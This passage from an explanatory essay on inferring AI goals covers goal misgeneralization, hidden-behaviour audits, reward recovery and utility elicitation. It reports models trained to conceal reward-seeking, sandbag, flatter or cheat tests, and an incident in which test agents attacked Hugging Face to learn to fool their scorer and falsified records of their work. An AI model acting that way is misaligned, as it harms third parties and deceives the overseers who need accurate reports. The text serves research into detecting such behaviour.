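error in the estimate of p ≤ √(2p(1 − p) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 for goals of 51 steps and 0.011 for goals of 5,001 steps. The behavior of an agent that can pursue only immediate results may reveal nothing about these probabilities, because the same policy can be best whatever they are. In a simulated world with 20 states, the method still recovered a fairly accurate model from agents that failed completely at some goals.

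The proof assumes that the agent can see the whole state of its surroundings, although *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) argues for the result without this assumption. The method recovers how the world really works, which a competent agent must have learned. To find an agent's false beliefs, the experimenter must instead assume that the agent's success rate would fall short of the best possible by at most the fraction δ if its own model were true. The explorer can't use either version, because she has no way to give her machine a goal.

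The statistician Leonard Savage showed that an observer can sometimes recover beliefs and desires together. Suppose the rover can choose between winning a battery if the cell is open and winning the same battery if a coin lands heads. If it bets on the cell, it thinks the cell is more than 50 per cent likely to be open, however much it wants the battery. But Savage's method requires the agent's ranking of every available action, while a policy shows only the actions the agent likes best. The agent must also satisfy strong axioms of rationality, and Richens and colleagues say that most current AI systems don't.

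### Concepts the observer lacks

In the cases so far, the observer and the agent have divided the world into the same categories. The medical AI's model, for instance, uses the same variables as the observer's records. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) points out that experimenters can't be sure their subjects see a task as they do. It proposes that an agent's categories depend on its goals. Someone crossing a road needs to notice the pedestrian signal, while someone hailing a taxi needs to notice which cars are taxis. If this is right, an observer can't always work out an agent's concepts first and its goals afterwards.

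Suppose an observer who knows only Newtonian physics watches an agent that understands quantum mechanics. The agent builds quantum computers because they help with many other projects. The observer doesn't know that such machines are possible, so when she sees the agent carefully putting certain pieces of matter in certain places, she concludes that it has oddly specific preferences about how matter is arranged.

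An observer who lacks one of the agent's concepts can need a much longer description of its goal. Suppose, in a simpler case, that the rover likes magnetic cells. There are eight of them, scattered over the three left-hand columns, and the observer has never heard of magnetism. She can describe the rover's goal as "somewhere in columns one to three", which takes about 6 bits. To specify which eight of the 33 cells in those columns it visits, she needs another 24 bits. A simplicity prior therefore makes the precise goal about 14 million times less probable than the vague one before she sees any evidence. An observer with a map of the magnetic cells could describe the precise goal very briefly, as "magnetic cells".

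More evidence partly corrects this. Each visit takes about 2 fewer bits to report if she already has the list of eight cells, so from the twelfth visit onwards the list makes her total message shorter. But she still doesn't understand the goal, so if somebody moved the magnets, she would expect the rover to keep visiting the old cells.

A Newtonian observer could add quantum mechanics to her language. Changing language alters Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, but that constant may include a whole theory of physics. Suppose quantum mechanics takes 50,000 bits to explain, and each new design of quantum computer then takes 100 bits to describe, compared with 10,000 if she lists its parts. The theory shortens her message only once she has seen six different designs. Copies of the same design wouldn't help, because she can describe it once and say how many there are. She also has to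 think of quantum mechanics before she can find out that it would shorten her message.

Even if she treats all goals as equally likely, the result depends on how she lists them. If all 121 cells are equally likely targets for the rover, the centre has a probability of 1 in 121. But if she treats each possible distance from the centre, from 0 to 10 moves, as equally likely, its probability is 1 in 11. Similarly, goals spread evenly in quantum terms could look, in Newtonian terms, like strong preferences for a few peculiar arrangements of matter.

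According to *A New Approach to Charity*, Davidson used the principle of charity to dispute the claim that different conceptual schemes can catalogue the same reality in different ways. The principle also helps the Newtonian observer. She can't see why anyone would want matter arranged so precisely for its own sake, so she should suspect that the devices do something for the agent. She could remove one and see whether the agent gets worse at its other projects. If it does, she can conclude that the device was probably a means to something else, even if she doesn't know how it works.

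## How well does goal inference work on real AI systems?

An observer can check her guess about an agent's goal only if she has another way to learn that goal. For an AI system, she might look up the reward its developers used in training. But a system can earn that reward reliably throughout training and still end up with a different goal.

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), researchers trained agents on levels that always had the coin at the far right, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 points for collecting the coin. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents tended to miss it and run on to the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with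 the coin in the middle of the level, and the agent typically ignored it.

The agents in *CoinRun* (2023) trained on 100,000 levels, and the coin was at the right-hand end every time. An agent that wanted the coin would have taken the same route as one that wanted to reach the right-hand end, so watching more of these levels wouldn't have helped an observer tell them apart. Choosing the simplest goal wouldn't have helped either, since both take only a few words to state and "go right" may well be the shorter. An observer who knew the reward function would probably have guessed, wrongly, that the agent wanted the coin. Bellot and colleagues showed that an agent can be unpredictable in new surroundings even to someone who knows its goal, which the observer here does not.

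Moving the coin shows that the agent wasn't simply after the coin, but not what it was after instead. It might have been heading for the end of the level, for the wall, or just to the right. An experimenter would have to build other levels to distinguish these possibilities.

Small changes in training can produce a different goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, agents trained with coins scattered over the rightmost 20 per cent of the level went on to collect coins anywhere. *CoinRun* describes an agent that trained on the usual levels, then learned to go for the coin during continued training in levels where the coin had moved, without any information about rewards there. So an observer inferring a goal from training needs to know which situations the agent met and how it learned from them, as well as what earned a reward.

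### Finding a behaviour that researchers have hidden

Researchers can be more certain of the correct answer if they implant a behaviour in a model and check that it is there. Investigators who don't know what the behaviour is then try to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) mentions two such contests from 2025. In one, Samuel Marks and others trained a language model to pursue high scores in ways its developers didn't intend, and then to conceal that objective. Three of the four teams that examined the model found it. In the other, investigators who could only send prompts and read the replies failed to identify models that were deliberately underperforming on tests.

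People can't play such a game twice because they know the answer after the first time. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator. They gave it 56 models to examine, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy or encouraging users to become emotionally attached to the model.

To instil each behaviour, the researchers trained some models on conversations that displayed it and others on 40,000 documents about fictional tests that had detected it. Many of these models confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. One method used only examples of evasive replies, while a stricter one also penalised confessions. An automated check confirmed that each of the 56 models still showed the behaviour it was trained to have more strongly than the original model did.

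The investigator could chat with each model and usually had one extra tool, which let it start the model's reply, make the model write the user's next message, or give the model plain text to continue outside a conversation format. The investigator examined every model 16 times with each tool. Each investigation ended with ten guesses and counted as a success if any of them was right. The table shows success rates averaged over all the models.

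| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's reply, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Records of conversations held by an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

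The best tools used only outputs. Five tools that read or changed the models' internal activity gave mixed results. They helped most with models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confessions. On these models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent, but continuing plain text with a helper reached 86.6 per cent. On models that had the stricter training, such tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. On the hardest models, which combined the stricter training with a behaviour learned from conversations, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

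More information can make an investigator do worse because some of it is misleading. The honesty adjustment often made models report faults they didn't have, and the investigator then wasted time on these. In other cases, the investigator had good evidence but didn't think of the right explanation. For example, one model cheated on programming problems by writing code that gave only the answers the tests expected. A tool that reads the model's internal activity picked up signs of competitive programming, but the investigator asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating.

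These rates may be too high for models whose goals nobody implanted. Ten guesses is generous, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training of this kind may leave traces that are unusually easy to find. A stronger investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5 might do better, though. The investigator also only has to describe what the model does. It can correctly report "it flatters users" without saying whether the model wants to please them or merely has a habit of praising people.

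### Recovering a reward from a model's replies

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to make two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, write less toxic text. The reward came from a classifier that scored toxicity. The researchers then tried to recover the reward function.

They then used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate this reward from the models' replies. They paired non-toxic replies from the trained model with toxic replies from the same model before training, and searched for a weighted sum of text features that scored the non-toxic reply higher. The reward function recovered from the smaller model classified 84.2 per cent of labelled sentences correctly, and the one recovered from the larger model classified 88.5 per cent correctly. Both figures were slightly better than the original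 classifier's.

The recovered reward was also useful for training the smaller model. It cut the model's probability of producing toxic text from 12.4 to 6.2 per cent, while the original reward had cut it to 6.7 per cent. For the larger model, neither reward made much difference.

But high accuracy doesn't show that the program found the original reward. If a recovered function is better than the original at spotting toxicity, the two must disagree about some sentences. The program produced a new version of the function after each of 60 rounds of training. Eight versions for the smaller model performed about equally well but assigned different rewards. Some mainly rewarded harmless text, while others mainly punished toxic text. Joselowitz and colleagues see this variety as a strength because a developer can choose the version that suits the task, but an observer who wants to know what the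 model's training rewarded can't tell which version is closest.

The researchers had also sorted the replies into toxic and non-toxic, which gave the program a large hint about which difference mattered. They advise anyone studying an unfamiliar model to choose prompts that capture "the property of interest", but that person would first have to guess the property.

In principle, she could use Korbak and colleagues' formula instead of guessing. The formula compares each reply's probability before and after training, so she would need access to both versions of the model.

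*Learning from Failures* (2025) instead concentrates on pairs of replies that are ambiguous or that the recovered reward function ranks in the wrong order. Pairs that every candidate function ranks correctly can't help the observer choose between the functions. The paper claims that concentrating on the difficult pairs provably reduces the ambiguity about which function is right.

### Asking a model what it prefers

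For most AI systems in use, nobody knows the true goals, so there is nothing to check an inference against. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models what they preferred. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They then asked each model to choose between two events at a time, answering only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders, so a model that always said "A" would appear indifferent.

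They then fitted a utility function to each model's answers. In their version, an outcome's utility varies randomly around an average μ with variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model chooses x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) ÷ √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. If a parrot has an average utility of 1 and a goldfish 0, and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses the parrot 84 per cent of the time.

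Larger models gave more consistent answers. A model's preferences form a cycle if it prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random preferences would form a cycle in a quarter of sets of three options, but the largest models' preferences did so in fewer than 1 per cent.

This result seems to hold for newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven recent models, covering religions, animals, countries and policies. The utilities correctly predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting.

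A ranking therefore compresses the answers well. Recording one answer for each of the 124,750 pairs among 500 outcomes takes 124,750 bits, while stating a ranking takes about 3,800. If the ranking predicted 94.4 per cent of the answers, an efficient list of exceptions would add about 39,000 bits, bringing the total to roughly a third of the raw record.

It is less clear that the ranking describes a goal. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time, but these were still only answers to questions. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* used fitted rankings in behavioural experiments and found a gap between the models' utilities and their behaviour, so a model that says it prefers one outcome may not work any harder to bring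 it about.

Some critics think the inconsistent answers come from the order of the options, their labels, or the practice of combining answers that a model gave under different instructions. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested this by keeping the instructions and the order fixed. The preferences still formed cycles, which followed a pattern instead of looking like random errors around one ranking.

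A model that switches between several rankings could produce such a pattern. Suppose it uses the rankings x > y > z, y > z > x, and z > x > y a third of the time each. It will choose x over y, y over z, and z over x two times in three. No single set of average utilities could fit these choices, because in Mazeika and colleagues' formula the outcome with the higher average is always chosen more than half the time. A single ranking could still predict most of a model's choices, just as Jones's simple pattern made money despite its errors. But an observer who treated the remaining choices as noise would miss the model's other preferences.

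Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that a model's answers alone can't show which of them are mistakes. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) deals with this by assuming noisy rationality and occasional random lapses. It combines fifteen kinds of economic choice because no single test can measure all the preferences in its utility function. It then compares the preferences inferred from these choices with those inferred from how models play strategic games. Agreement between the two would be better evidence of a stable preference than consistency within one questionnaire.

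Another way to test consistency is to vary an outcome gradually. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) does this in seven steps that weaken or strengthen whatever seemed to make the outcome attractive or unattractive. For example, a model that favors an outcome because it saves lives should favor it more strongly when more lives are saved.

Such checks matter because small errors in utility can have large consequences. Mazeika and colleagues worked out how many lives in one country a model would trade for lives in another. They fitted the utility of N lives with a curve:

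U(N) = a × ln N + b

Mazeika and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They modeled the value of N lives in each country as a ln N + b. If a is 1 for both countries, Japan's b needs to be only 2.3 higher to produce this ratio, and rewording the questions in a way that moved b by 0.7 would double or halve it. They also note that a model may deny any such preference when asked outright. They treat the pattern in the pairwise choices as the real preference and the denial as superficial. But the choices and the denial are both answers to questions, so favoring one over the other requires an assumption about which questions reveal what a model wants.

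### Why did OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on a set of cybersecurity tasks called ExploitGym. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then let three outside researchers study the agents' behaviour at its offices for six days. Two were from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one was from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety.

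METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seem to have been more interested in finding out how the program that scored them worked than in stealing the answers, which would be the obvious guess about their goal.

Part of the evidence is that the agents no longer needed the answers. Many had tasks that couldn't be done by the method their instructions required. Within hours, they found another way to get the answers, but they believed the scorer would read a record of their work and fail them for using the wrong method, so they wanted to learn how to fool it. OpenAI hadn't included such a check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed. An observer who assumed they knew this would have struggled to see why they cared about the scorer.

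METR could also read the agents' private reasoning in about 1,300 transcripts. It had AI agents list the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when recruitment peaked, and one agent could have several motives.

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To get information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of other agents' work | 89 |
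| To obtain passwords or computing resources to share | 66 |
| To see what they could find | 44 |
| To carry out a task that another agent had assigned | 25 |
| To reset the software they were supposed to break into | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

The analysis classified around 60 per cent as mainly motivated by understanding or reaching the scorer, and roughly 30 per cent as mainly motivated by finding solutions or records. METR is cautious about these numbers because it had no time to check the classifications in detail. It also thinks the two motives were often hard to separate, since another agent's records might also show how the scorer worked.

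The analysts weren't entirely independent, because they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5 per cent of the attackers. They often adopted the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about, and METR couldn't rule out that the analysts had misled it. METR also couldn't experiment on the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had shut it down.

The general conclusion looks sounder than the percentages, because both the agents' situation and their words support it. Their ultimate goals are less clear. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks but would give the others useful information. This looks like altruism, and some described it that way, but at least one reasoned that its own chances were already close to zero, so it had little to lose. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained agents to cooperate in certain cases,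 and some may have taken messages from other agents as instructions. All these explanations predict much the same behaviour, and METR's investigation didn't cover how training had produced it.

### When an agent knows that someone is watching

The agents also tried to change the evidence about themselves. About 7 per cent of the transcripts METR studied contain false records of what an agent did. All the examples METR found were small tests, though it couldn't rule out subtler ones. In the cases METR saw, the agents' stated purpose was to fool the automated scorer rather than people.

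The agents made little effort to disguise their reasoning. METR isn't sure why, but suggests that OpenAI's policy of trying not to train on such reasoning may have contributed. If so, the reasoning was useful evidence partly because the agents didn't expect it to affect their scores.

Most methods of goal inference assume that an agent behaves the same whether or not anyone is collecting data. Suppose the rover wants to reach a corner but goes to the centre whenever the observer's camera is on. Every trip she records makes her more confident that it wants the centre. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the usual proofs that a goal is identifiable no longer apply when an agent can recognise an evaluation and the evaluator can run only finitely many tests.

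Tests are less informative the more often the agent recognises them. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that an agent has a hidden aim. If it has one, it conceals the aim whenever it recognises a test and reveals it otherwise. If the agent recognises 90 per cent of tests, passing 20 of them lowers the probability of a hidden aim to 11 per cent. If it recognises 99 per cent, the probability falls only to 45 per cent. If it recognises every test, the probability stays at 50 per cent however many it passes.

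The observer can respond by varying who seems to be watching. One of Sheshadri and colleagues' models gives only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and behaves normally with everyone else. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this, because the investigator had no reason to say it worked at Anthropic. When the investigator and a helper used the tool that made the model write the user's messages, the model invented users from Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies. With the milder training against confessions, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on the version trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the version trained on conversations.

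None of the tools that used the model's internals helped in that case, but such tools can suggest experiments that the observer wouldn't have thought of. Another model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when it discussed specific laws. With one version of this model, the investigator found the bias in one of 16 attempts when it could only chat with the model, and in eight when it also had a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can label. Some of these features concerned regulation and criticism of government, so the investigator asked about particular policies until the bias appeared.

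Reading a model's internals doesn't automatically solve the problem that a model may tailor its answers to its audience. Mazeika and colleagues trained simple programs to predict a model's utilities from its internal activity. For larger models, the predicted utilities were nearly as accurate as those fitted directly to the answers, so the activity contains information about how the model will answer. But the programs learned from the same forced choices, so if a model chose its answers to please the person asking, the programs would have learned to predict those answers.
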